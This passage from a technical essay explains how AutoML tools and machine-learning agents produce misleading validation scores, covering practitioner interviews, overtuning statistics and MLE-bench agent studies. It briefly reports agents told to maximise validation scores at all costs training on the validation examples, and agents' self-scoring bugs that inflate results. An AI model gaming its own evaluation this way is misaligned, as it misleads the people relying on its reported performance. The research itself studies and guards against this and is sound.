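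Two other projects, both using Google's Vertex AI, show that a model with high average precision can still miss many cases. Average precision summarises, over all possible thresholds, how well a model finds cases without raising false alarms. The X-ray classifier in *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* had an average precision of 0.987 but missed about 23% of the fractures. The eye-disease classifier in *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* had a lower average precision, 0.974, but missed only 9% of the patients who needed referral. These are wrong predictions rather than errors in building the pipeline, and the two datasets are too different to compare the models. But a clinician who looked only at average precision would wrongly expect the X-ray classifier to miss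 a smaller share of cases.

### What practitioners report

Interviews can cover months of work, while a trial lasts only about an hour. Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Whither AutoML?*, interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML in their jobs, mostly data scientists, engineers and researchers. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 people in companies and government, 12 of them managers. Only eight of the 29 were active users of AutoML. Ten were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it, so much of what they said was based on expectation rather than experience.

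The two groups broadly agreed that AutoML saves time on modelling. Xin and colleagues' participants rated the improvement in efficiency at 4.1 out of 5. One said they had looked at 50 models in the time a manual team took to review two or three. One novice's project, however, took longer because they explored the many unfamiliar kinds of model the tool suggested.

Automated tools save time on only part of the job. Xin and colleagues' participants spent roughly half their time preparing data and did about 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. One of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants said that just bringing data together took 40–50% of the team's time. If preparation takes half of a project and stays manual, even instant modelling can at most halve the project's length. Much of the leakage described earlier also begins during preparation.

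Participants were slightly less enthusiastic about model performance. They rated the improvement at 3.88, described the gains as often incremental, and didn't think better accuracy alone justified adopting a tool. One researcher found that the tool's complicated pipeline did worse than a simple penalised regression, but said that AutoML had elsewhere found good models that they would never have tried by hand. The second experience is relevant to human error because an automated search can correct for an analyst's habit of tuning only a favourite algorithm.

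Xin and colleagues list "fewer errors" during training as a benefit of AutoML, but they credit it to a single participant, a data scientist at a small healthcare company who was identifying objects in videos. The tool had given this person a model with a reported accuracy and precision of 94%, but when the team tried it, they "didn't see anywhere close to that". They spent a couple of hours trying to work out how the model was built, and the data scientist eventually went back to building models by hand.

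The wider literature may rely heavily on that one account. For *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations of Industry-Leading AutoML* (2025), Quaranta, Azevedo and colleagues collected 54 academic and 108 practitioner sources published between 2017 and 2022. They grouped the statements in these sources into 18 benefits and 25 limitations. Twenty-three sources reported better model performance and 20 reported higher productivity. Five reported the benefit labeled "minimize inaccuracies" in the review, and the only academic source among them was Xin and colleagues' interview study. The AutoDS trial, in which researchers counted errors, is not among the five.

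The larger counts also need care, because a source can support a claim without measuring it. Quaranta and colleagues mark which statements rest on evidence, but their practitioner sources include 67 articles from Gartner, a business advisory firm, and they selected only sources that mention a tool from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. Ten sources report performance problems, and four academic papers are listed as support for both better performance and performance problems. In one of the four, models did better when data scientists prepared the data by hand. The study of the two physicians is listed under problems because their models did poorly on some tasks with more than two labels.

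### Whether non-experts should use the tools

Interviewees disagreed most sharply about who should have access to automated tools. A supply-chain manager with no formal training told Xin and colleagues that AutoML brought "the democratization of advanced analytics" to people without experience. The same prospect alarmed several of Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's participants. One said that the tools "may just allow people to make stupid mistakes easier!" and another would restrict them to data scientists. These were mostly worries about what might happen, rather than reports of mistakes they had seen.

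The disagreement depends partly on what would happen without the tool. One participant conceded that people with doctorates could always build a better model, but said that they were busy with bigger problems, so for an ordinary analyst "You can either do good or you can do nothing." This is a reasonable argument that the tools are useful, but it makes it harder to argue that they prevent errors. If nobody would have built a model by hand, the tool has prevented no manual errors, and any fault in its model is an additional one. Suppose a company's experts build ten models a year and three are faulty. With an AutoML tool, its analysts build 100 and ten are faulty. The error rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the number of faulty models has risen from three to ten.

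Experienced users seem to take some precautions. Five of Xin and colleagues' participants built models by hand to compare with the tool's. Another used AutoML as a quick test of the data and cleaned the table manually if the tool turned up anomalies. Another valued the tool's records because a successor could see a project's history after its data scientist had left. These habits address errors, including the lost records described earlier, but they depend on users knowing what to look for.

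### Working with language models

The tools in the trials and interviews so far searched a fixed set of options. People now often ask a language model to write or repair the pipeline's code, which gives them more freedom and more code to check.

Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, asked eight students with some knowledge of machine learning to fix a faulty script with ChatGPT. The session lasted an hour, including surveys, a quiz and an interview. The script used a random forest to predict who had a high income, and the researchers had planted three problems in it: nothing limited the complexity of the trees, the data were split without shuffling, and the rarer class had too little influence. They scored the repaired scripts on held-out data using F1, which combines the share of high earners that the model identifies with the share of its high-earner predictions that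 are correct.

The original script scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' scripts scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse. Yet every student had fixed, or tried to fix, at least one of the three problems, and two had solved them all. Bo and colleagues explain that a partial solution could severely damage performance, so a student could fix a problem and end up with a lower score.

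Students who did better on a short machine-learning quiz at the start also got higher final scores. The correlation was 0.93, although with eight people that figure is very uncertain. Those who asked ChatGPT specific questions generally did better than those who asked it what was wrong and followed its suggestions. The study had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT helped overall. The students used GPT-4o mini, a small model that today's agents far surpass.

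A stronger model would write better code, but it would still need information about what the data mean. The researchers solved the second problem by shuffling the rows before splitting them, which was appropriate for their income data but would not be for a forecast of next year's hospital deaths.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, studied people using agents for whole projects. They began with seven regular users of AI tools, who complained that the agents produced too much output to follow. Three of the seven did not inspect each step and relied on the tool unless a result looked wrong. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It is also a poor way to catch leakage, which usually makes results look unusually good, so a model with 99% accuracy might not get their attention.

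The researchers then built MUSE, a second agent that reads the first agent's log while the first agent works. MUSE summarises the log at five levels of detail, flags suspicious steps with warnings and helps the user write checks. They tested it with 15 people split into three groups. The group with MUSE finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% faster than one of the other groups and 9% faster than the other, and felt more confident about their results. With only about five people per group, the 9% difference, which is less than two minutes, could easily be chance.

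The extra confidence does not necessarily mean that people check better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display, which listed the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The tasks involved answering questions, not building models, so the result may not carry over to pipelines. If it does, better displays would save reviewers time and make them more confident, but reviewers would be just as likely to approve a pipeline with a data leak.

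## Why the best of many validation scores is too good

Even a pipeline without leaks or coding errors can have a validation score that is too high. Every validation score depends partly on chance, because different patients in the validation data would give a different score. A search that keeps the highest of many scores tends to select one that was raised by chance, and that advantage does not carry over to new patients.

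### One hundred equally good models

Suppose the hospital turns to a harder problem, predicting which patients will be readmitted within a month, and every configuration in the search is truly 80% accurate. Each would be right about 80% of future patients, so it makes no difference which one the hospital uses. On 500 validation patients, the score of a single configuration has a standard error of

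$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A given configuration has only about a 1.3% chance of scoring 84% or more. But if the search tries 100 configurations and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches 84% is nearly three in four.

The expected best score of $K$ independent configurations with true accuracy $p$, on $n$ validation patients, is roughly

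$$p + m_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. The table gives the results for the hospital.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score, 500 patients | Expected best score, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.4% |
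| 1,000 | 85.8% | 81.8% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of trials, since $m_K$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. Going from 100 configurations to 1,000 adds only 1.3 points. The amount of validation data matters more. Validating on ten times as many patients cuts the excess by about two-thirds.

Real configurations differ in quality, so a search finds some real improvement as well as luck. Suppose the true accuracies are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the noise. Of 100 configurations, the one with the highest validation score would have an expected score of about 86.3% and an expected true accuracy of about 83.2%. The hospital would gain about three points of accuracy from the search, roughly half the gain suggested by the validation score.

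### Similar models share their luck

The table assumes that the scores are independent, but they never fully are. The hospital scores every configuration on the same 500 patients, so if those patients happen to be easy, all the scores go up together, and this shared luck doesn't affect which configuration the search selects. One configuration can beat another only on patients that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

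Two unrelated models that are each 80% accurate would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on about 68% of patients. If every pair agrees on 92% of patients instead, their scores have a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of $\rho$ between all pairs multiplies the expected excess by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which here is one half. The best of 100 configurations would then score about 82.2% instead of 84.5%.

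In practice, models do resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pairs of classifiers agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The researchers also ran an automated search over neural network designs. Twenty configurations picked from it at random had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% for independent models that accurate. By the formula above, that much similarity would remove roughly a third of the excess.

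All of this evidence comes from image classification, and Mania and colleagues leave open whether other tasks behave the same way. A search like Auto-WEKA's, which tries trees, regressions and neural networks, may well produce less similar models than one that adjusts a single network.

### Gap, overtuning and regret

Ordinary overfitting, like that of the very deep tree described earlier, happens while one configuration trains, and validation data expose it. Choosing between configurations causes further problems, which *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines separately.

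Write $v(\lambda)$ for the validation error of configuration $\lambda$ and $e(\lambda)$ for its true error on new cases, which test data can estimate. Let $\lambda_t$ be the configuration tried at step $t$, and $\lambda^*_t$ the incumbent after that step. Then:

$$\text{validation-test gap} = e(\lambda^*_t) - v(\lambda^*_t)$$

$$\text{overtuning} = e(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} e(\lambda^*_s)$$

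$$\text{test regret} = e(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t} e(\lambda_s)$$

The gap is the difference between two measurements of the same configuration. Overtuning compares the final incumbent with the best earlier incumbent, and test regret compares the final incumbent with the best configuration the search tried.

| Trial | Validation error | Test error | Becomes the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | Yes |
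| 2 | 18% | 20% | Yes |
| 3 | 19% | 19% | No |
| 4 | 17% | 21% | Yes |

The search returns the fourth configuration. Its gap is 21 − 17 = 4 points. Overtuning is 21 − 20 = 1 point, because the hospital would have had a better model if it had stopped the search after the second trial. Test regret is 21 − 19 = 2 points. The third configuration was the best, but it never became the incumbent, so stopping early would not have returned it.

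Schneider and colleagues also define relative overtuning, which divides overtuning by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first one. Here the best incumbent improved on the first by two points, from 22% to 20%, and the final one was one point worse than the best, so relative overtuning is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the final configuration is no better than the first, and above 1 the hospital would have done better to keep the first.

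A gap between validation and test error does not harm the choice of model if the validation ranking is right. Schneider and colleagues give an example of two configurations with validation errors of 30% and 20% and test errors of 40% and 35%. The gaps are large, at 10 and 15 points, but the search still picks the better configuration. If every configuration's validation error were too low by the same amount, there could be no overtuning. In the hospital example, the winner's score is 4.5 points too high, but the choice does no harm because all 100 models are equally good.

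The gap still matters to anyone who uses the score itself. If the hospital has decided to release only a model with at least 82% accuracy, the inflated score will lead it to use a model with 80% accuracy on its wards.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that the choice was good either. If the validation error goes from 20% to 19% while the test error goes from 17% to 19%, the final incumbent has no gap but two percentage points of overtuning. Overtuning requires only that validation and test errors differ for some incumbent during the search.

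Neither overtuning measure is suitable for ranking search methods. A search that tries only one configuration cannot overtune, however bad that configuration is. Schneider and colleagues contrast such a search that ends at a test error of 35% with a longer one that overtunes by 2 points but ends at 22%. Relative overtuning can also look alarming when there was little to gain. For example, a search that loses all of a possible 0.2-point gain has a value of 1.

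### Two earlier accounts

The warning is much older than AutoML. Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, called it "folklore" and set out to explain it for validation data that contain errors. He concluded that a model with a higher validation error can be the better choice.

The reason is easiest to see with wrong labels. Suppose the hospital's records give the wrong outcome for 25 of the 500 validation patients. A perfect model would appear to make 25 mistakes. A model that appears to make only 20 must agree with at least five of the wrong records, and each of those is a real mistake. If the search tries enough configurations, it may find such a model and choose it over the perfect one. Ng's remedy is to estimate how many candidates a search can compare before it starts to overfit, and then pick a model at a matching percentile of the validation scores instead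 of the top one. This beat picking the top scorer in the one domain he reports, though Schneider and colleagues describe it as overly cautious when the data contain little noise.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed how the effect develops during tuning. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each from a known formula, so they could calculate true errors instead of estimating them. On each dataset they tuned a classifier step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

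They traced this to the variance of the validation score. If $g$ is the estimated error of a configuration and $G$ its true error, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g-G)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[g]-G\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(g).$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Researchers often recommend an estimate because it is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples. But a search has only one sample, and it picks the settings with the lowest estimated error on that sample. Cawley and Talbot drew 100 validation sets of 64 cases for a single training set. The average of the 100 error estimates was close to the true error, yet the settings chosen with individual validation sets ranged from severe underfitting to severe overfitting. With 256 validation cases, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best settings.

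Their most striking comparison used 13 standard datasets and two versions of a classifier that judges new cases by their similarity to old ones. The simple version measures similarity with one scale for all features. The flexible version has a separate scale for each feature, so it can do everything the simple one can and more. On eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had a lower average cross-validation error but a higher average test error. On a dataset of heart patients with 170 training cases, the flexible version had 14 hyperparameters and a test error of 22.8%, while the simple version had two hyperparameters and a test error of 16.7%. The extra hyperparameters gave the search more ways to fit chance patterns in a small sample. The flexible version was clearly better on only one dataset, which had 1,300 training cases.

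### When each trial depends on earlier scores

For a fixed list of configurations, there is a limit on how far selection can mislead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the validation score of one model chosen in advance is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $K$ scores is that wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the total to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that covers all $K$ scores at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

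$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 500 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is 6.1 points for one configuration, 9.1 for 100 and 10.3 for 1,000. These margins are wider than the excess in the table because they have to hold for every configuration, whatever its true accuracy. They hold even if the scores are not independent.

The list of candidates has to be fixed before anyone sees a validation score. Random search meets this condition, but Bayesian optimisation does not, because its proposals depend on earlier scores. An analyst or a machine-learning agent who looks at results before writing the next version also fails to meet it. Both cases are adaptive reuse of the validation data.

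Under adaptive reuse, $K$ has to count every configuration the search might have tried if the scores had come out differently. The first score on 500 patients can take 501 values, and each could lead to a different second proposal. By the hundredth trial there are up to $501^{99}$ possible paths. The formula still holds, but the margin is about 79 points, too wide to be useful.

An adaptive search can inflate the best validation score much more than a fixed list of candidates can. Suppose the outcomes of the 500 validation patients were coin tosses, so that no model can truly beat 50%. If a program submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees their scores, the best will score about 55.6%. The program can then reverse every list that scored below 50% and predict each patient's outcome by a majority vote of the 100 lists. Each list is now slightly better than chance on these patients, and the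 vote combines the small advantages. The combined prediction scores about 64%, but its accuracy on new patients is still 50%. Mania and colleagues note that in the worst case the error for this kind of strategy grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln K/n}$ for a fixed list.

The same problem occurs in ordinary statistics. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst selects the variables that look promising, fits a model with them to the same data, and runs a standard significance test. The test doesn't account for the selection, so it overstates the significance of the result.

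### Counting what the search has learned

Most searches don't come close to the worst case. Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same benchmark images for years, and the classifiers that do better on the old images generally also do better on newly collected ones. Searches overfit less than they could partly because the models they compare are similar, and perhaps also because very little information about the validation data reaches the final model.

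Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, develop this second idea. Suppose somebody could rebuild the final model from the training data and a short message, without seeing the validation data. If the message must come from a set $\mathcal{M}$ that was fixed in advance, the search can end in at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ different models, however many trials it ran and however it chose them. The union bound then applies with $|\mathcal{M}|$ in place of $K$:

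$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A message of 20 bits can pick out about a million models. That gives a margin of 13.2 points for the hospital's 500 patients and 4.2 points for 5,000. The limit doesn't apply to the coin-toss program because describing its final vote takes 100 bits, one for each of the 100 lists, to record whether the program reversed it.

One way to keep the message short is to restrict what the search sees. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a competition leaderboard that reveals a new score only when a submission beats the previous best. Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that returns only one bit per submission, indicating whether it improved on the previous best. The search then learns about the validation data only through the string of these bits. Running the search in advance on every possible string would produce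 a fixed list of models, and the union bound covers that list.

With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the first of which is automatic, the list covers only about 14 million ways to arrive at the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With the hospital's 500 patients, the margin for the seventh would be about 15 points. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for large validation sets.

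### Two experiments with research agents

Bertran and colleagues tested whether real searches fit through such narrow channels, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus model. An agent suits this test better than a human researcher because a new copy has no memory of earlier runs. They used eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text. Seven had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation cases, and the eighth, a language-modelling task, had 5 million validation tokens (words or parts of words).

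In the first experiment, an agent called the explorer improved a model over up to several hundred trials, seeing a numerical validation score each time. Another agent then compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received the prompt and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. The researchers did this at each of the 41 points where an explorer had reached a new best score. At 38 of them, the reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet, and the third was on another image dataset.

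In a language-modelling run, about 30 of the explorer's choices differed from the defaults. The reproducers still matched the explorer when the prompt was cut to 16 tokens, but did much worse with eight, which left no room for details such as the batch size. Sixteen tokens are enough only because the reproducer already has extensive knowledge of machine learning and can expand an abbreviation into working code.

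The 5% tolerance makes the result look stronger than it is on some datasets. In classifying the sentiment of sentences, reproducers with an empty prompt averaged 91.1% accuracy and the best model an explorer found with one-bit feedback scored 94.3%, so an agent that knew nothing of the strategy would have passed. The test is harder to pass on the synthetic gene data, where the corresponding figures were 61.8% and 74.9%.

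The formal guarantee for prompts is also weak. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the margin for 5,000 cases is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and that it covers the reproducer's model but not the explorer's.

The second experiment replaced the numerical scores with one-bit answers. The explorers did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The agents seem to have made little use of the exact scores and to have needed to know only whether a change had helped. For the five classification datasets, a sharper version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

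These small differences alone don't establish that compression is the reason. Large validation sets would have kept the excess small with or without compression. At 94% accuracy on 5,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so even trying 300 independent configurations would inflate the best score by only about one point. A language model may also have seen some of these public datasets during its own training. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain the results, but do not rule it out.

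They then tried to make the agents overfit, to see whether compression fails when it should. They told the agents to maximise the validation score at all costs, let them read the validation examples, and on several tasks made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points, the explorer's validation result was more than 10% better than its held-out result. At all 38, a reproducer with a 128-token prompt fell more than 5% short of the explorer. It also fell short at six of the other 64 points, and those six were false alarms.

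This is a good result for detecting blatant misuse. The agents had mostly trained on the validation examples, which is leakage, and a 128-token prompt can't carry thousands of examples. But the same check could miss an unlucky choice among legitimate configurations. The fourth configuration in the table of trials above would be as easy to describe in a few words as the second, so a reproducer could rebuild it faithfully and reproduce its overtuning.

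### Why nobody notices

Ordinary overfitting is easy to spot because the training error is far below the validation error. Overfitting to the validation data doesn't make the code fail, and it leaves no such sign in the search's own output. The incumbent's validation score never gets worse during a search, and it tends to improve as the search runs longer, whether the search is finding better models or only models that happen to score well on the validation data.

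A reader who knew the number of trials could discount the winning score, but the recorded number is often too low. Sauer and colleagues point out that people commonly try several ways of preparing the data by hand without realising that this is a form of tuning. If the hospital's analyst tries three ways of filling in missing values, runs a search of 100 configurations after each, and keeps the best result, the final log will list only 100 of the 300 configurations tried. An exact correction would also require knowing how similar the models were.

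Cross-validating the chosen model afterwards doesn't solve the problem if the search has already used all the data. Cawley and Talbot compared this shortcut with nested cross-validation. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, although the classifier had only two hyperparameters. On many of the datasets the difference was as large as the usual difference between competing algorithms, so a researcher who used the shortcut for one algorithm and nested cross-validation for another could easily conclude that the worse one was better.

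The model that scored 84.5% on the validation data will score about 80% when the hospital tests it on its separate file. A hospital without such a file would discover the gap only if it checked the model's performance on the wards, and it might then blame a change in its patients.

Overtuning stays hidden even then. The hospital tests only the final incumbent, so it never learns that an earlier one would have done better. It could test them all, but choosing among them by test score would turn the test data into validation data and bring back the same problem. With 500 test patients, a one-point loss is also smaller than the standard error. To measure overtuning, researchers have to record test scores for every incumbent across many searches, and keep those scores away from the software that chooses among them.

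## How often automated search overfits, and what reduces it

Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in seven published collections of search records that include both validation and test scores. The records cover hundreds of datasets and algorithms ranging from linear models to large neural networks. All of the searches used random sampling or a fixed grid of configurations.

About 60% of the analysed runs had no overtuning, meaning no earlier incumbent had a better test score than the final one. Roughly another 10% lost less than a tenth of the improvement the search had found, and about 20% lost more than that but not all of it. The last 10% lost the whole improvement or ended with a configuration that did worse than the first one tried.

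These percentages exclude about 38.5% of the runs. Calculating relative overtuning involves dividing by the improvement in test score, so the result is meaningless when that improvement is close to zero. Schneider and colleagues therefore dropped every run in which the test score improved by less than 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1. Out of 1,000 runs, they would drop about 385. Of the remaining 615, about 370 would show no overtuning and about 60 would lose all of their improvement.

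The dropped runs include those in which the first configuration had the best test score and the search replaced it with a worse one, because those runs had no improvement to divide by. The share of all searches that end up worse than they began could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

Chance in the test data, by contrast, inflates the measured overtuning. The calculation compares the final incumbent with whichever incumbent had the best measured test score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. With two equally good incumbents, the calculation would show some overtuning about half the time. Some of the small losses in these records are probably due to this noise.

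Overtuning also varied greatly across the seven collections. One, which tuned neural networks on four regression datasets, had almost none, although each search covered 62,208 configurations. In two others, more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% lost all the gain from tuning, even though each search covered only a few hundred configurations. The number of trials matters less than what the search scores and how much data it has.

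### What makes overtuning more likely

One of those two collections came from an experiment that varied the conditions systematically. It has 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten two-class datasets. Each search tuned one algorithm, using 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases for training and validation and another 5,000 for testing. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how each condition changed the odds of overtuning (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't). The table gives their estimates as multiples.

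| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | 0.62 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.25 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | 2.06 |
| Neural network instead of a penalised linear model | 3.32 |
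| XGBoost instead of a penalised linear model | 3.81 |
| CatBoost instead of a penalised linear model | 5.00 |

XGBoost and CatBoost build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Like the neural network, they are more flexible than a linear model and have more settings that a search can tune to quirks of the validation data. The ranking of algorithms varies across the collections, though. In two of the others, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned most.

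Overtuning was slightly more common with log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily, than with accuracy, but the typical loss from overtuning was less than half as large. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. On 100 validation cases it can change only by whole percentage points, so the incumbent is replaced less often, and a single lucky case can be enough to replace it. Across the other collections, two-class problems scored by ROC AUC were more prone to overtuning than multiclass problems scored by log loss.

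The estimated odds of overtuning rose as searches got longer, peaked after about 380 of the 500 configurations, and then levelled off. The analysis is exploratory and ignores interactions, so the hospital can't use it to determine whether cross-validation helps CatBoost more than it helps a linear model.

The same experiment included two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3. Their odds of overtuning were 9% and 21% higher than random search's, but when they did overtune, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. HEBO also chose configurations closer to the best one it had tried.

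### Why other studies seem to disagree

*Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, is less favourable to Bayesian optimisation. They ran random search and SMAC3 on 64 datasets, 100 times each, with 250 configurations per search, and measured the validation-test gap rather than overtuning. With a single validation split, SMAC3's final configuration scored on average 3.3 percentage points higher on validation data than on test data for two-class problems, and 2.9 points higher for multiclass problems. The median was 2.3 points for both.

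Schröder and colleagues also separated the effect of adaptive reuse from the luck of picking the top score. They averaged the gap over every configuration proposed at a given step, whether or not the search kept it. For random search, that average should stay near zero throughout. For SMAC3, it rose significantly on 25 of 29 two-class datasets and 16 of 19 multiclass ones, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

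On a census dataset with 500 validation cases, SMAC3's last proposals had an average gap of about 0.8 points, while the configuration it selected had a gap of 2.2 points. This suggests that most of the excess still came from picking the top score. More validation data reduced the gap for both methods, but faster for random search. SMAC3's gap was 1.1 times random search's with 100 validation cases and 3.3 times with 5,000, although SMAC3 still found better models.

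The two studies are compatible because a search can have a larger gap and still make a better choice. The searches also differed in scope, since Schröder and colleagues let SMAC3 choose among 17 classifiers and many ways of preparing the data, whereas each search in the controlled experiment tuned a single algorithm.

*Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool* (Fabris and Freitas, 2019) studied a complete AutoML product. According to Schneider and colleagues, it used 17 datasets and found that validation-test gaps were common on datasets of 1,000 cases or fewer. Search time was not significantly related to the size of the gap, which seems to contradict the steady rise in SMAC3's gap. Schröder and colleagues point out that the study ran the tool only once per dataset. With 17 single runs, a modest trend would be hard to distinguish from noise. Auto-sklearn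 also combines several of its best configurations into one model, so a single lucky configuration has less influence on the result.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Kaggle competitions, where competitors see a score on a public part of the test data after each submission but are ranked at the end on a private part. According to Schneider and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues analysed these competitions in 2019 and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public part. Roelofs and colleagues attributed poor results on new data more to differences between the datasets than to reuse of the test data.

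Sample size probably explains much of the contrast with small-data studies. If the public part has 10,000 cases, the best of 1,000 independent models that are all 80% accurate should score only about 81.3% on it. Real submissions resemble one another, which reduces this excess further, and Kaggle limits how many a team can make each day. The hospital has 500 validation patients and software that can score a configuration every few seconds, so it is much closer to the experiments where overtuning was common.

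### Agents choosing among their own submissions

Researchers usually test machine-learning agents on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives the training data, writes pipelines, and is ranked against the people who entered the original competition. It can produce dozens of candidate submissions in a day, but it has to choose one without seeing any test scores.

Agents often fail to submit the best pipeline they have written. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on an earlier group of agents in which choosing the final submission by its test score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. For two of the four agents in those experiments, this change helped as much as using test scores throughout the search.

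No agent could capture all of this improvement, because nobody can choose by test score in practice. The highest of many test scores is also partly due to luck, so even an excellent selection method would leave some gap.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared five ways of organising an agent's work. All five used the language model GLM 5.2 and had 24 hours for each of 29 of the MLE-bench competitions. The scores in the table are percentiles, the percentage of human entries the agent beat. The selection gap is the difference between the submission with the best validation score and the one with the best test score.

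| Way of working | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3–9.6) |
| Revise promising or little-explored attempts | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5–5.4) |
| Always revise the best attempt so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0–5.1) |
| Always revise the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4–2.9) |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8–3.2) |

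The independent attempts and the continuous session produced almost equally good best submissions, so nearly all of the five-point difference between their chosen submissions came from selection. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good chosen submission, however. Always revising the latest attempt had a gap of only 2.2 points, but its chosen submission was hardly better than that of the independent attempts because it produced fewer good submissions.

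Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the continuous session chose better because its scores could be compared with one another. An agent working in one session tends to keep the same validation split and scoring code, while in independent attempts each new agent designs its own. One agent might report 84% on an easy set of validation cases and another 82% on a hard set, and the program comparing them would pick the first model even if the second were better. The researchers did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, much of the gap has little to do with how many submissions the agent compares.

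### Noise, faulty code or overfitting

An agent that scores its own work can get a misleadingly high score in several ways. The random split may happen to be favourable. The scoring code may contain a mistake. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs that produced perfect validation scores on any split, and the search then built on a worthless result. Or the agent may truly overfit, making changes to its pipeline that help only on the validation cases.

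AIRA2, an agent system built at Meta, prevents the agent from scoring its own pipelines. Before the search starts, a program splits the labelled data once, and the agent trains its pipelines on 80% of it. A separate program scores each pipeline on another 10%, whose labels the agent never sees, and reports only the score. After the search, the system uses the remaining 10% to choose the final submission.

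The researchers ran this system on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, and compared it with a version in which the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentiles.

| Hours of search | Agents score themselves | Separate program scores them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

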